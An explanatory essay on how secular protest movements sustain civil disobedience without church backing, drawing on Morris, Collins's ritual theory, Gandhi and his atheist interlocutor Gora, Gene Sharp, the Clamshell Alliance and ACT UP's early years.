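# How secular movements sustain civil disobedience without a religious tradition

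## What does a religious tradition give people who break the law together?

Civil disobedience is open, nonviolent and deliberate lawbreaking for a moral or political end, usually by people who accept arrest. The term goes back to Henry David Thoreau, the American essayist, who went to jail in 1846 for refusing to pay a poll tax in protest at slavery and the war against Mexico. Thoreau acted alone, but the campaigns that made the method famous in the twentieth century, Gandhi's in India and the civil rights movement in the American South, needed thousands of people who would go to jail together and still turn up the following month. Both relied on religion to get them. In the South, the Black churches had members, money, buildings and songs well before the bus boycotts of the 1950s.

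Many later movements have had no church backing. ACT UP began using civil disobedience over AIDS in the late 1980s, and Extinction Rebellion began using it over climate change in 2018. A few small groups now protest against the development of advanced AI, some of them illegally. These movements ask much the same of their members as the church-backed ones did. To judge how well they have managed, we need a fairly exact idea of what the churches supplied.

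### Terms

Most philosophical discussion of civil disobedience starts from the American philosopher John Rawls, who defines it in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience* as a "public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually meant to change a law or policy and addressed to the majority's sense of justice. Rawls also expects people who disobey to act "openly with fair notice" (quoted in Mandle and Reidy, *Civil disobedience*, 2015) and to accept the legal consequences to show that they respect the law in general.

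The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* surveys criticisms of several of these conditions. Fair notice can defeat a protest, because the police will be waiting for anti-nuclear activists who announce that they will trespass on a military base. Some theorists hold that civil disobedients may never coerce, but by 1968 Martin Luther King thought appeals to conscience were insufficient without "some form of constructive coercive power". The simpler definition in the opening sentence leaves both questions open.

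Rawls allows people to break one law in protest at another. When Rosa Parks kept her seat on a Montgomery bus, she broke the ordinance she objected to. A climate protester who sits down in a road doesn't object to traffic law, but no law requires people to warm the planet, so she can't protest by breaking one. Most of the secular movements are in her position, and they have to persuade onlookers that their lawbreaking has something to do with their grievance.

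Direct action is a wider term that covers any protest, legal or illegal, that intervenes in the thing it opposes rather than only petitioning others to act. The bus boycott that followed Parks's arrest was direct action because it took fares away from a segregated bus company. A secular movement is one with no sponsoring church and no required religious belief. Such movements still have many religious members, who sometimes form their own groups, as Christian Climate Action has within Extinction Rebellion.

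### What a church supplies

The sociologist Aldon Morris made the best-known case for the churches' importance in his 1984 book on the origins of the civil rights movement. *The Role of the Black Church in the American Civil Rights Movement* (2023) lists what he said they provided: an organised mass base, clergy who were skilled at managing people and largely financially independent of white society, regular funds, and places where people could plan tactics and commit themselves together. Understanding Society's *Aldon Morris on the Civil Rights movement* (2023) quotes him also counting cultural resources, such as music and oratory, among the things organisers could turn into power.

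For people who intend to break the law, the list needs some filling out. A church can offer them:

- An authority above the law. A believer can hold that God forbids what the city requires, and can say so to opponents who profess the same faith.
- Rites. Everyone in the room already knows the hymns and when to stand.
- A standing community, which met before the protest began and will go on meeting after it ends.
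- Money, and rooms to meet in.
- Care for people in jail and for the families who lose a wage while they are there.
- Discipline: practice in keeping rules together, and years of sermons against violence.
- A reason to continue after failure. The Black churches preached what Morris calls redemptive suffering, and a congregation that believes suffering can redeem does not have to read a beating or a lost campaign as proof that it was wrong to try.

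A secular group may find some of these easy to replace, for example by renting a hall. The authority and the reason to continue look very hard to replace, since in a church both rest on belief.

### The Montgomery mass meetings

A secular body, the Women's Political Council, made the first move in the Montgomery, Alabama, bus boycott of December 1955, the usual example of a church-based movement. Macmillan's *Montgomery and Mass Protest* recounts how the council got teachers and students to hand out fliers urging Black residents to stay off the buses. On the first day of the boycott, the new Montgomery Improvement Association held a mass meeting in a Baptist church. The association's president was King, then a 26-year-old pastor.

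Ralph Abernathy, a fellow minister, went to the meeting with Martin Luther King Jr. In *Abernathy remembers the first meeting of the Montgomery Improvement Association*, he recalls being instructed either to call the protest off or, "if indicated", to continue it until the city addressed their grievances. The leaders had had one successful day and feared that a longer boycott would collapse, but it lasted more than a year.

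According to the Equal Justice Initiative, the association held mass meetings twice a week for the first few months, in different churches around the city, with songs and readings from Scripture. The ministers presented the struggle as a moral duty rooted in Christian doctrine, and cooperation between denominations brought in people of different classes who might not otherwise have sat together. The association also ran the volunteer car pools that got people to work. Morris (1999) adds in *A Retrospective on the Civil Rights Movement* that the music and the form of worship connected the boycotters to a tradition of protest going back to slavery.

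Some items on the list came from elsewhere or came later. Pamela Oliver's *lecture/reading notes for Social Movements classes* (2014) follow Morris's account of how people learned nonviolence. The Fellowship of Reconciliation, a pacifist organisation, began training King and others when the boycott was already under way, using lectures, workshops and eventually a comic book. Morristhinks people accepted the lessons partly because they fitted what the churches already preached. Care for prisoners is clearer in 1960, when students began sitting in at segregated lunch counters and the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, the ministers' organisation that King led, paid bail. The reason to continue was tested in Albany, Georgia, where mass arrests in 1961 and 1962 won no concessions. The ministers went on to Birmingham in 1963 with a much more careful plan, and Oliver notes that religious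 fervour helped people to be brave there.

The church as such accounted for less of this than photographs of marching clergy suggest. Many Black churches stayed out of the struggle altogether. *Who Joined the Sit-ins and Why* analyses a 1962 survey of 255 students at Southern Black colleges and finds that those who attended church often were less likely to have joined the sit-ins, though the presence of activist ministers made protest more likely. The result cannot be applied directly to the adults of Montgomery, because the survey covered students and sit-ins, but it does count against the idea that piety alone leads people to break the law. Mobilising a congregation seems to have depended on a willing minister.

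The churches also brought their own hierarchy, which a secular movement does not inherit. Ella Baker, one of the civil rights movement's most capable organisers, clashed with the ministers over how to run it, and Morris describes how male sexism limited what women could do in it.

### How ritual works, with or without a god

Sociologists have a more developed theory of the rites than of anything else on the list. It begins with the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, who tried to explain religion as a social fact in *The Elementary Forms of the Religious Life* (1912). He drew on accounts of Aboriginal Australian clans, whose members spent most of their time on routine work such as hunting and gathering and only occasionally assembled. Gathering excited them and made them feel united, which Durkheim called collective effervescence. He argued that people in this state feel a force larger than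 themselves, and that this force is real because it comes from the group. Since they don't recognise its source, they attribute it to whatever is at the centre of the occasion. For the clans this was the totem, which became sacred, so on Durkheim's account a clan that worships its totem is worshipping itself.

Durkheim thought that morality had the same source. He saw the sacred as what people value without calculating its use or harm. This matters for civil disobedience because someone who weighs what one more arrest would achieve against what she would suffer for it will usually stay at home.

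The American sociologist Randall Collins, in *Interaction Ritual Chains* (2004), rebuilt Durkheim's idea as a mechanism with working parts. It needs four ingredients:

1. People are physically together, so that they affect one another by their bodily presence.
2. There is a boundary, and everyone has a sense of who is taking part and who is not.
3. They focus on the same object or activity, and each becomes aware that the others are doing so.
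4. They share a mood.

The third and fourth ingredients reinforce each other. As people become more absorbed in the same thing and more aware of one another's absorption, they feel the common emotion more strongly, which absorbs them further. They fall into a shared rhythm, as a crowd does when it sings. If this builds far enough, Collins expects four results. Participants feel solidarity, a sense of belonging to the group. Each leaves with what he calls emotional energy, a mixture of confidence, enthusiasm and readiness to act. Certain words, gestures or emblems come to stand for the group, and members defend them against disrespect. Members also acquire moral standards, feeling that it is right to stand by the group and wrong to betray it.

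The Montgomery meetings fit Collins's model fairly well. They brought several hundred people together in a church, and segregation had already drawn a boundary between them and outsiders. The preacher and the hymns held people's attention, and the crowd could express its anger and fear. Collins argues that emotional energy and the meaning of symbols fade unless people renew them, so meeting twice a week would make sense for people walking miles to work. This is an interpretation of Montgomery through the model, and no one measured these effects at the meetings.

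None of Collins's ingredients for a successful ritual involves God. Set prayers and ceremonies help only so far as they focus attention, and without a shared emotion they leave what he calls an empty ritual. His successful examples include the crowds of the French Revolution, who improvised their rites, and sports fans, who treat a team's emblem as sacred. He writes so little about worship that *The rite stuff*, a review in The Christian Century, points out that the theory applies to it as well. If Collins is right, a secular movement can use the same process as a church. The church's advantage is then practical, because it already has rituals that work and a congregation that comes every week anyway.

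The advantage of a religious tradition may still be large. Collins describes forced rituals, in which people have to work at seeming enthusiastic, and says these drain the participants, especially whoever is leading. A movement that designs a ceremony in a planning meeting runs that risk. Collins also doubts that people can get the full effect of a ritual by telephone or screen, but he offers this as a hypothesis, without systematic evidence, and he was writing before video calls became common.

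One activist's testimony gives the theory some secular support. In October 2019, police arrested Timothy Stacey, a scholar of religion-like practices in politics, at an Extinction Rebellion action in Amsterdam as he lay in the street with his limbs linked to other protesters'. He knew the group only from a few short meetings. In openDemocracy's *How myth, ritual and magic sustain social movements like XR*, he writes that he came to realise he had made himself available for arrest less for the climate than for the people beside him. Collins would predict this loyalty, and it did not depend on belief in a god. But Stacey had a professional interest in finding it, and loyalty that forms within weeks may fade as quickly. He worries about the days between protests, because he thinks non-religious people often lack the tools to turn their ideals into a daily practice.

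The model leaves much unexplained, especially where a cause gets its authority. A lynch mob has all four ingredients. Its members presumably go home feeling solidarity and moral certainty, and the theory gives no reason to prefer their certainty to that of the boycotters. Collins explains why members feel sure, but moral authority, as the term is used from here on, is the readiness of outsiders to treat a group's claim about right and wrong as deserving a hearing. The Montgomery ministers could appeal to a Bible their opponents also read and to equal rights, which most Americans claimed to believe in, and neither of these came from the mass meetings.

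The model also does little to explain why anyone goes to a first meeting. Morris wrote in 1999 that social movement theory had no viable framework for explaining why oppressed people at certain moments find the moral courage to make extraordinary sacrifices. Emotional energy may partly explain the courage of people who already attend meetings, but it cannot fully explain what Parks did on her bus ride home.

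### Three tests

These gaps suggest what to ask of any movement that breaks the law without a church.

A movement's moral authority has to rest on more than its members' conviction. It needs a basis that people outside the group already respect, whether that is science, the testimony of those who are suffering, or a principle the law is supposed to uphold.

A religious tradition gives people rituals, which here means repeated, patterned group acts that focus attention and mark something as more important than ordinary interests. A vigil or a song can fit that definition and still have little effect, so the test is whether people leave more willing to act and more attached to one another than when they came.

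Something must also hold members together when taking part brings hardship. Solidarity is easy to show at a rally, so the evidence for it is who pays the fines, who visits members in prison, and how many people still come to meetings a year after a campaign has failed.

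## Can Gandhian nonviolence be practised without religious belief?

Gandhi thought his nonviolence could not be practised without religious belief. *Qualifications and training of a Satyagrahi*, a selection from his newspaper articles, includes a 1939 list of what he thought essential in anyone joining his campaigns, which begins with a living faith in God. He predicted that people who trained without it would probably fail at the critical moment. Secular movements have still learned a great deal from him, mostly through Western writers who kept his methods but left out the belief in God.

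### Satyagraha

Satyagraha, Gandhi's name for nonviolent resistance, literally means holding firmly to truth. He coined the word in South Africa because he disliked the English term "passive resistance". He was leading the Indian minority there against discriminatory laws in the years before the First World War. In *Non-Violent Resistance* (1951), a posthumous collection, Gandhi explained that passive resisters such as the British suffragettes avoided violence because they were weak, and might use it if the occasion seemed to demand it, while a satyagrahi, a person who practises satyagraha, rules it out.

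His argument for doing so runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody knows the absolute truth, and what looks true to one person may look like error to another.
2. So nobody is competent to punish someone else for being in error.
3. That leaves patience and sympathy as the means of winning an opponent over.
4. Patience with an opponent who holds power over you means suffering, so the resister takes the pain of the dispute on himself.

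An atheist could accept all four steps. But doubting one's own judgement is a better reason to avoid hurting others than to go to prison for a belief that may be wrong. In *Hind Swaraj*, his 1909 tract on Indian self-rule, Gandhi replied that a resister who is mistaken harms only himself. That makes the suffering permissible, but it doesn't explain why anyone would accept it.

Part of Gandhi's explanation was that the resister's suffering affects the opponent. The satyagrahi aims to convert the opponent, not coerce him, and Gandhi thought suffering could get through to people who wouldn't listen to argument. This requires the resister to practise ahimsa, which means non-harm and which Gandhi also called love. Under the rules he published in 1930, a civil resister doesn't get angry, swear or insult anyone, and if a crowd attacks an official, he protects the official at the risk of his own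 life.

Gandhi thought people needed preparation to practise nonviolence. In *Hind Swaraj* he asked for perfect chastity, even within marriage, as well as poverty, truthfulness and fearlessness. At his ashrams, the communal settlements where his closest followers lived under vows, residents cleaned latrines, ground flour and prayed twice a day. He wanted a nonviolent army to train by nursing the sick and rescuing people from fires and floods. A secular group could adopt many of these practices, but probably not chastity.

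A secular movement couldn't copy Gandhi's view of failure. In *Qualifications and training of a Satyagrahi*, he holds that satyagraha has no time limit and no limit to suffering, and therefore no defeat. He believes that victory comes from God and that the satyagrahi's part is to suffer. Someone who shares this belief doesn't need to see results, but anyone else will want to know after a year or two whether the suffering is doing any good.

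### From "God is Truth" to "Truth is God"

Gandhi tried to make room for unbelievers. For years he had said that God is Truth, but around 1929 he began to say that Truth is God. He gave his reasons in a 1931 talk in Switzerland, which his newspaper printed and which survives as *Truth Is God*. He had also considered describing God as love, but he thought the word had too many meanings in English. He said that people had committed atrocities in God's name, while even atheists accepted the power of truth, and some denied God because they were looking for it. He added that the Sanskrit word for truth, *sat*, literally means that which exists.

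The new formula let an atheist join without saying anything he thought false, but it also let Gandhi count him as a believer against his will. Gandhi told his Swiss audience that Charles Bradlaugh, the Victorian atheist politician, was really a God-fearing man because he feared truth, though he admitted that Bradlaugh would have rejected the description.

Gandhi said that truth is what the voice within tells you. He saw the danger that anyone could use this to justify breaking any law. He complained that everybody was claiming the right of conscience without any discipline, and said that people should take vows of truth, chastity, nonviolence, poverty and non-possession before claiming to hear the voice. The vows therefore also had a public use, because outsiders can't inspect a person's inner voice but can see whether she lives on very little and keeps her temper. Secular activists who are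 willing to live this way can earn a hearing too.

### Whom may one fast against?

Gandhi's rules for fasting show how much he thought the method depended on the relationship between the two sides. He fasted often but advised almost everybody else not to. In a 1924 text, reprinted in *Fasting in Satyagraha*, he says one cannot fast against a tyrant, because that would do a kind of violence to him. One can fast only against a "lover", and only to reform him, as a son might fast for a parent who drinks. He would not fast to reform General Dyer, the officer whose troops killed hundreds of people at Amritsar in 1919, because Dyer regarded himself as Gandhi's enemy.

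*Fasting And Satyagraha*, another selection of Gandhi's writings, adds conditions. The faster must have tried everything else, must want nothing for himself, and must not imitate anyone or be attached to success. If he takes up a bad cause, his friends have a duty to let him die. In *Non-Violent Resistance*, Gandhi calls it intimidation when a creditor fasts at a rich debtor's door. Most public fasts failed his tests, and he called them hunger strikes. By the same standard, activists who have gone on hunger strike outside AI companies would have to show some bond with the people inside.

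The rule exists because a fast is supposed to work on the conscience of someone who already cares about the person fasting. Against anyone else it can only work as pressure. Gandhi conceded that even a good fast might push people to act against their will to save a life they loved, but he thought the risk worth taking. His fast in September 1932 shows how serious that risk was. He fasted in prison against a British plan to give separate electorates to the "untouchables", the people at the bottom of the caste system. B. R. Ambedkar, their most prominent leader, had fought for the plan but gave it up within days, apparently because he could hardly let Gandhi die rather than because the fast had changed his mind.

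Gandhi judged some of his own fasts harshly. In 1939 he fasted at Rajkot, a small princely state, and asked the Viceroy to put pressure on its ruler. He decided that this request had made the fast impure, because he had wanted a result and had lost faith that love would produce one. A secular hunger striker will nearly always want a result. She can meet Gandhi's conditions that a fast be unselfish and a last resort, but if she drops his condition against wanting a result, he would not have recognised her fast as satyagraha.

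### An atheist in the ashram

Goparaju Ramachandra Rao, known as Gora, provided the best test of Gandhi's claim in Gandhi's lifetime. He was a Brahmin who lost his college lectureship in 1940 for expressing atheist views and went to work against untouchability in the villages of south India. Every full moon he and his friends held a cheap dinner at which forty or fifty people of all castes ate together. He met Gandhi in 1944 and argued with him on and off until Gandhi's death. Gora tells the story in his short 1951 book, *An Atheist with Gandhi*.

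Besides asking Gandhi to tolerate unbelief, Gora argued that belief in God makes people worse at resisting. In Calcutta during the Bengal famine, he had seen starving people drop dead beside stalls full of fruit and sweets. There were far too few police to stop them from taking the food. The shopkeepers weren't cruel, since they wept and paid for soup kitchens. Gora concluded that rich and poor both believed God or fate had given each his place. He told Gandhi that without this belief, people would rely on themselves.

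This explanation of the famine isn't convincing. People who are starving to death are often too weak to riot, and Gora had no starving atheists to compare them with. His village work is better evidence, because he got people to break caste rules without appealing to God. Gandhi replied, fairly, that Gora could have run the same programme without atheism.

Gandhi nevertheless became much more accepting of Gora's atheism. In 1941 he wrote to Gora that atheism was a denial of self and refused to see him. When they first met, Gandhi said he might have to fast against the spread of atheism, and Gora said he would fast against Gandhi's fast. By March 1945, by Gora's account, Gandhi said he could not call his own theism right or Gora's atheism wrong, that results would decide between them, and that he would help Gora even though their methods were opposed. When Gora's daughter became engaged to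 a man from an "untouchable" caste, Gandhi agreed to hold the wedding at his ashram "in the name of Truth". He was assassinated before it took place, but the ashram kept his promise and left God out of the ceremony.

Gora wrote down his conversations with Gandhi from memory and had reason to portray him as friendly, so the letters he prints are more reliable evidence. In April 1946 Gandhi told Gora that Gora's thought and practice were far superior to his own, but insisted that they differed fundamentally because Gora consciously ignored God and Gandhi relied on God. Arne Naess, in *Gandhi's Political Ethics. Part Five*, first published in 1965, quotes the compliment but attributes the letter to Gora, which makes a large concession by Gandhi look like a disciple's politeness. Naess still seems broadly right that Gandhi had little interest in atheism as a doctrine and judged an atheist by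 what he did and whether he was seeking the truth.

Gora kept most of Gandhi's discipline but dropped the prayers. He cleaned latrines and ground flour at the ashram, lived simply, and accepted that some of his relatives would shun him. He and his co-workers were often in jail between 1942 and 1944. He agreed with Gandhi that moral conduct has to be open, with people doing what they say and saying what they do. His son-in-law spent two years at the ashram and sat through the prayers without reciting them.

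K. G. Mashruwala, who edited Gandhi's newspaper after Gandhi's death, wrote in his introduction to Gora's book that Gora succeeded because he was essentially a man of religion, even though he called himself an atheist. But if every unbeliever who persists in nonviolence is considered secretly religious, no evidence could disprove Gandhi's view that nonviolence requires religious belief. Mashruwala also pointed out that Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister, was not a theist, and Nehru spent about nine years in British prisons.

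Gandhi warned D. Ramaswamy, one of Gora's young co-workers, that without a living faith he would be disappointed when he faced failure, and might regret the good jobs he had turned down. Gora doesn't seem to have felt such disappointment or regret. The Beacon's *From a 'Culture of Conversation'* describes a life spent in public service and in promoting marriages between castes, and he lived until 1975. But he was unusually stubborn, and he served his time in jail as part of a national movement full of believers. His life shows that an atheist can keep the discipline of Gandhian nonviolence, but it doesn't show whether thousands of atheists could.

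### From soul-force to strategy

Richard Gregg, an American lawyer who had lived in India and stayed at Gandhi's ashram, wrote the first influential adaptation of Gandhi's ideas for Western readers, *The Power of Non-Violence* (1934). He called the mechanism moral jiu-jitsu. An attacker expects his victim to fight back or run, and either reaction would confirm that he is in an ordinary fight. If the victim does neither and shows no fear or hatred, the attacker loses his moral balance, much as a wrestler stumbles when his opponent gives way. He becomes unsure of himself and begins to notice how he looks to bystanders. Gregg explained this through psychology, so readers didn't need Gandhi's theology to follow it, though they still needed to feel some goodwill towards the attacker.

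Krishnalal Shridharani, who had joined Gandhi on the 1930 Salt March, presented satyagraha in *War Without Violence* (1939) as a technique with stages, running from negotiation through boycotts to parallel government. He thought Westerners could use it without its religious trappings. In *Conquest of Violence* (1958), the American political scientist Joan Bondurant argued that one could practise satyagraha without sharing Gandhi's religion or asceticism, but not without sharing his purpose. In her account, the satyagrahi tests her own view of the truth against her opponent's and hopes to reach something both can accept. People who only want to win may be nonviolent, but Bondurant would not call what they do satyagraha. *The Myth and Meaning of the Gandhian Concept of Satyagraha*, which draws on Bondurant, makes the similar criticism that many people who use satyagraha don't understand it.

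Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, gave up that purpose as a requirement. He had begun as an admirer of Gandhi, but, as Brian Martin puts it in *The politics of Gene Sharp*, he moved away by giving nonviolent action a pragmatic rationale. His main work, *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), lists 198 methods. An opponent may be converted, but he may also make concessions because they are cheaper than a fight, or lose the ability to resist. Sharp's argument has four main steps:

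1. Rulers have no power of their own. They depend on sources such as authority, skilled people, money and the ability to punish.
2. Other people supply all of these. Even punishment needs police officers and jailers who will carry it out.
3. People obey for various reasons, including habit, self-interest and fear, and they can stop.
4. So if enough people refuse to co-operate, and keep refusing when the ruler punishes them, the ruler loses power.

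Theorists now distinguish principled nonviolence, which people hold as a moral duty, from strategic nonviolence, which they choose because they expect it to work. Sharp's argument, the standard case for strategic nonviolence, requires people who "keep refusing" but no premise about God or the opponent's conscience. *Power in Nonviolence Theory*, in The Oxford International Encyclopedia of Peace, explains that Sharp thinks punishment produces obedience only because people fear it. Gandhi thought people could lose that fear through vows and faith. Sharp recommended training, good organisation and solidarity, which are more widely available but perhaps less reliable.

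Martin (1989), an Australian social scientist broadly sympathetic to Sharp, raised the best-known objection to the theory in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*. He argues that dividing society into rulers and subjects leaves out structures such as capitalism, patriarchy and bureaucracy. A dictator needs his subjects to obey, but it is much less clear who rules a market, or who would have to withdraw consent to bring down rents in general. Kate McGuinness (1993), in an article with the same title, applies the objection to relations between men and women, where she argues that power does not rest on consent in several important ways.

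Sharp's defenders can reply that consent here means co-operation, not agreement. A wife who does the housework because she is afraid is still supplying labour that she could withhold. This reply saves the theory but limits it, since a woman who refuses alone in her own home may simply get hurt, and success then depends on whether others will refuse with her. Martin himself also defends Sharp's picture, which he thinks is a far better tool for activists than structural theories. Activists can use it to identify people whose co-operation matters, whereas a theory of capitalism may leave them with nothing practical to do.

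People protesting against a technology face a further difficulty because they have little co-operation to withdraw. Indian villagers could refuse to pay taxes that the British needed, but a government doesn't need peace activists to keep its bombers flying. The activists have to fill the jails, get in the way, or persuade people who do have something to withhold.

### Trafalgar Square and Seabrook

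The philosopher Bertrand Russell, a lifelong critic of religion, founded the Committee of 100 in Britain in 1960 with Michael Scott, an Anglican priest, and others who thought legal marches against nuclear weapons were not working. The committee tried to fill the jails with protesters. Russell justified breaking the law by its consequences, because he thought nuclear war was likely and that newspapers ignored arguments against the bomb unless somebody did something startling. Other members were pacifists who had studied Gandhi, so people who held nonviolence as a principle joined the same sit-down protests as people who used it as a strategy.

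In September 1961 a London magistrate sent Russell, then 89, to prison for a week because he would not promise to keep the peace. On 17 September the organising group, less than a year old, drew thousands of people to a banned sit-down in and around Trafalgar Square. Police arrested 1,314 of them by the usual count, and about 350 more people at Holy Loch, the Scottish base for American nuclear submarines.

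The Committee then turned to air bases. Fewer people came than it had hoped, and the government prosecuted six organisers under the Official Secrets Act, five of whom got eighteen months in prison. The Committee never again drew the numbers of that September, and it disbanded in 1968. A sympathiser who joined expecting mass arrests to make the government give way had good reason to leave when it didn't. But a lack of faith can't explain the whole decline, because the longer sentences would have frightened believers too, and the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests made the danger seem less pressing.

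The Clamshell Alliance, which formed in 1976 to stop a nuclear power station at Seabrook, New Hampshire, paid much more attention to keeping its members united. Everyone who planned to occupy the site had to take nonviolence training and join an affinity group. These groups, often of five to fifteen people, train and act together and support members who are arrested. Some members of each group stayed outside to deal with lawyers, employers and pets. The groups sent spokespeople to a council, and decisions needed consensus.

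Little of this was new or entirely secular. The name "affinity group" comes from Spanish anarchists of the 1920s and 1930s, whose small cells relied on friendship and trust, and the American anarchist writer Murray Bookchin brought it to the United States in the 1960s. The training came from the civil rights workshops, where people practised being insulted and hit. Quakers had made decisions without voting for three centuries, and Sukie Rice and Elizabeth Boardman, who worked for the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker body, did much to bring training and consensus to Clamshell.

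About 2,000 people occupied the site on 30 April 1977, and the next day police began arresting them, 1,414 in all. Many refused bail, and the state held them in National Guard armouries for up to two weeks. This backfired, because the detainees, with nothing else to do in the crowded halls, held meetings, ran workshops and sang. The setting fits Collins's account of solidarity very well, since the detainees were together in one place, behind locked doors, with a shared grievance. People who had met at a training session went home as friends and organisers, and groups elsewhere in the country copied the model.

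In 1978 some of the Clamshell Alliance's leaders accepted the state's offer of a legal rally in place of another occupation at Seabrook, without properly consulting the affinity groups. The rally was large, but the alliance split in its first serious quarrel, partly over whether cutting the fence would be violent. Deciding by consensus made the split harder to mend. Quakers wait in silence for what they take to be God's guidance, and a member who blocks a decision is supposed to be following conscience rather than preference. Without that belief, an objection easily becomes a veto. One of the two reactors planned at Seabrook opened in 1990.

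### When the tactic seems to be failing

Gandhi's followers have a strong argument against Sharp. Someone who uses nonviolence only because it works has a reason to abandon it when it stops working. She is certain to suffer, her own contribution to victory is tiny, and she has no objection to violence if it begins to look more effective. Gandhi saw this happen in the Indian National Congress, the main party of the independence movement. Most of its leaders had accepted nonviolence as a policy rather than a creed, and in 1940, with Britain at war, they parted from him and offered to help defend India by force in return for self-government. Near the end of his life he concluded that what he had taken for satyagraha had mostly been passive resistance, the weapon of the weak that he had wanted satyagraha to replace.

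Sharp's side has a good answer for one kind of failure, which is repression. He expects rulers to hit back, and expects them to lose support for their violence if the resisters stay disciplined, a process he called political jiu-jitsu after Gregg. Someone who understands this doesn't take a beating as proof that the campaign has failed, just as a soldier doesn't give up at the first casualties. Soldiers also endure a great deal for the people next to them without thinking that the war is holy.

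Religious faith doesn't settle the matter as neatly as Gandhi suggested either. In 1922 he called off a national campaign that many colleagues thought was succeeding, because a crowd had killed policemen at Chauri Chaura. His principles kept the movement nonviolent, but only by stopping it. Believing that there is no such thing as defeat can also keep people using a useless tactic for years. The ministers who lost at Albany asked what had gone wrong instead of simply continuing to suffer, and they did better at Birmingham as a result.

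The strategic view looks weakest when protesters are ignored. Sharp can explain why police violence may help an activist's cause, but if the police are polite, the fines are small and nothing changes, his theory implies she should try another tactic. That is sensible advice for a campaign, but it is not much use to someone already serving eighteen months for the old tactic, and it gives no reason why the next tactic should be nonviolent.

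An unbeliever can be nonviolent on principle, because the principle need not be religious. Gora wanted to achieve equality without violence because he thought all human beings were one family, and he didn't expect God to help. Sharp had also acted on principle. As a young man he spent nine months in an American prison for refusing conscription during the Korean War, and he can't have expected his refusal to end the war.

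## How did ACT UP turn mourning into civil disobedience?

ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, formed in New York in March 1987. By then AIDS had killed close to 20,000 Americans, most of them gay men, and the first approved drug for it, AZT, came out that month. For the next several years, ACT UP's members broke the law together while burying their friends. They deliberately got angry, which Gandhi's rules forbade civil resisters to do, but they stayed almost entirely nonviolent.

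The playwright Larry Kramer usually gets the credit for founding ACT UP. In a speech at New York's Lesbian and Gay Community Services Center, he attacked the Gay Men's Health Crisis, a service organisation he had helped to set up and now thought politically useless. ACT UP formed at the Center on 12 March. Deborah Gould, a sociologist who belonged to ACT UP's Chicago chapter, thinks this version leaves people out. In *AIDS Activism and the Politics of Emotion*, a 2009 interview with Gary Kinsman, she said that activists in San Francisco had been holding sit-ins since September 1986, and that members of two small New York groups came to the founding meeting.

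One of those groups, the Silence=Death Project, consisted of six men who had been meeting to talk about their lives. Avram Finkelstein, one of the six, recalled on the LGBTQ Podcast (2026) that they were afraid of dying alone and that the conversation always ended in politics. They designed a poster with the words SILENCE=DEATH under an inverted version of the pink triangle that homosexual prisoners wore in Nazi camps. In small print at the bottom, they urged readers to "turn anger, fear, grief into action". ACT UP adopted the poster as its emblem.

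### The authority of people with AIDS

People with AIDS had claimed the right to speak for themselves four years before ACT UP formed. In June 1983 about a dozen gay men with the disease met at a health conference in Denver. They could expect to live about 18 months, according to APLA Health (2023), a Los Angeles health organisation, and the law gave them almost no protection. In their statement, *The Denver Principles* (1983), they rejected the word "victims", accepted "patients" only as an occasional description, and called themselves People With AIDS. They wanted seats on the boards of the organisations that served them, and a place in every AIDS forum "with equal credibility". They also accepted a duty to be open about their health with their sexual partners and not to endanger them.

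ACT UP used this claim against the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which kept unproven drugs off the market to protect patients. Unlike healthy people who called for looser rules, people with AIDS were proposing to risk their own bodies, and they could add that waiting would probably kill them. WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025) reports that the agency had refused to release a promising drug because it blinded some people in trials, and that some patients answered that they would gladly risk blindness to stay alive. An official might think this unwise, but could hardly tell these patients that they didn't understand what was at stake.

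This authority had limits. A person can learn from being ill what he is willing to risk, but not whether a drug works. Much of the public was also unwilling to listen. The conservative writer William F. Buckley had proposed tattooing people who carried the virus, and several governments were considering quarantine. The ministers of Montgomery could quote a Bible that their opponents respected, but many of ACT UP's opponents thought it condemned the people who were dying.

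### Learning the drug system

ACT UP's members also drew authority from expertise. They taught themselves enough about drug trials and regulation to argue with the people in charge. Before the protest at the FDA in October 1988, the group gave demonstrators a handbook of more than forty pages on the approval process so that ordinary picketers could explain the complaint to reporters.

ACT UP wanted the FDA to approve drugs once they were proven safe and theoretically effective, and to end trials in which some people with AIDS unknowingly took a placebo. Researchers could test a new drug against an existing one instead. It also wanted insurers to pay for experimental treatment. Southern Voice's *1000 Challenge FDA; 176 Arrested* (1988), a report in an Atlanta gay newspaper, also reports demands for a public registry of trials and for trials to admit more women, people of colour, drug users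 and children.

The two kinds of authority supported each other. Patients who could discuss trial design were harder to dismiss as merely desperate, and because they might be dead in three years, they were also harder to put off until the next meeting. But activists who had learned the science quickly could be wrong. Some demonstrators at the FDA were selling dextran sulfate, an imported drug that people with AIDS had great hopes for. Researchers soon found that the body absorbs very little of it when swallowed.

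### Monday nights

Anyone could attend ACT UP's Monday meeting in New York. Members debated and voted on proposals, while committees and affinity groups did most of the work. The Clamshell Alliance, by contrast, had let a few objectors stop everyone else. In an interview with the organisers' magazine The Forge, Sarah Schulman, a member who later wrote a history of ACT UP, argues that movements don't need consensus. ACT UP members who disliked an action could stay away and plan another.

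ACT UP learned civil disobedience from the peace movement. Jamie Bauer had been active in the Women's Pentagon Action, in which hundreds of women protested against militarism in 1980 and 1981. According to the Voluntown Peace Trust (2022), which runs a former pacifist training centre in Connecticut, Bauer trained ACT UP members who then trained many more. fightback.nyc, a project that re-enacts ACT UP's work, describes a short session at a Monday meeting before a big 1989 protest at City Hall. The trainers had everyone form small groups, sit down as if in the street, and practise going limp for the police. They hoped this would persuade people to come to a longer session.

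Large parts of ACT UP's manual, *Civil Disobedience Training*, come from a handbook by the War Resisters League, a pacifist organisation. The manual describes typical trainings of up to eight hours, in which two trainers lead 10 to 25 people in acting out arrests and talking about their fears. Its rules for demonstrations ban violence, running, throwing rocks, recreational drugs and anything that could pass for a weapon, including nail files. Anyone who wants to paint graffiti must do it openly and take responsibility for it.

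The manual is much less strict about feelings. It reprints Martin Luther King's principle that a nonviolent resister refuses to hate, but it also calls anger "a sign of life" and advises people to allow for it. It notes that many activists are reluctant to accept Gandhi's demand for suffering, and that some feminists think women are already under too much pressure to sacrifice themselves. A furious person could follow these rules because they governed her actions and didn't require her to love opponents such as the FDA commissioner.

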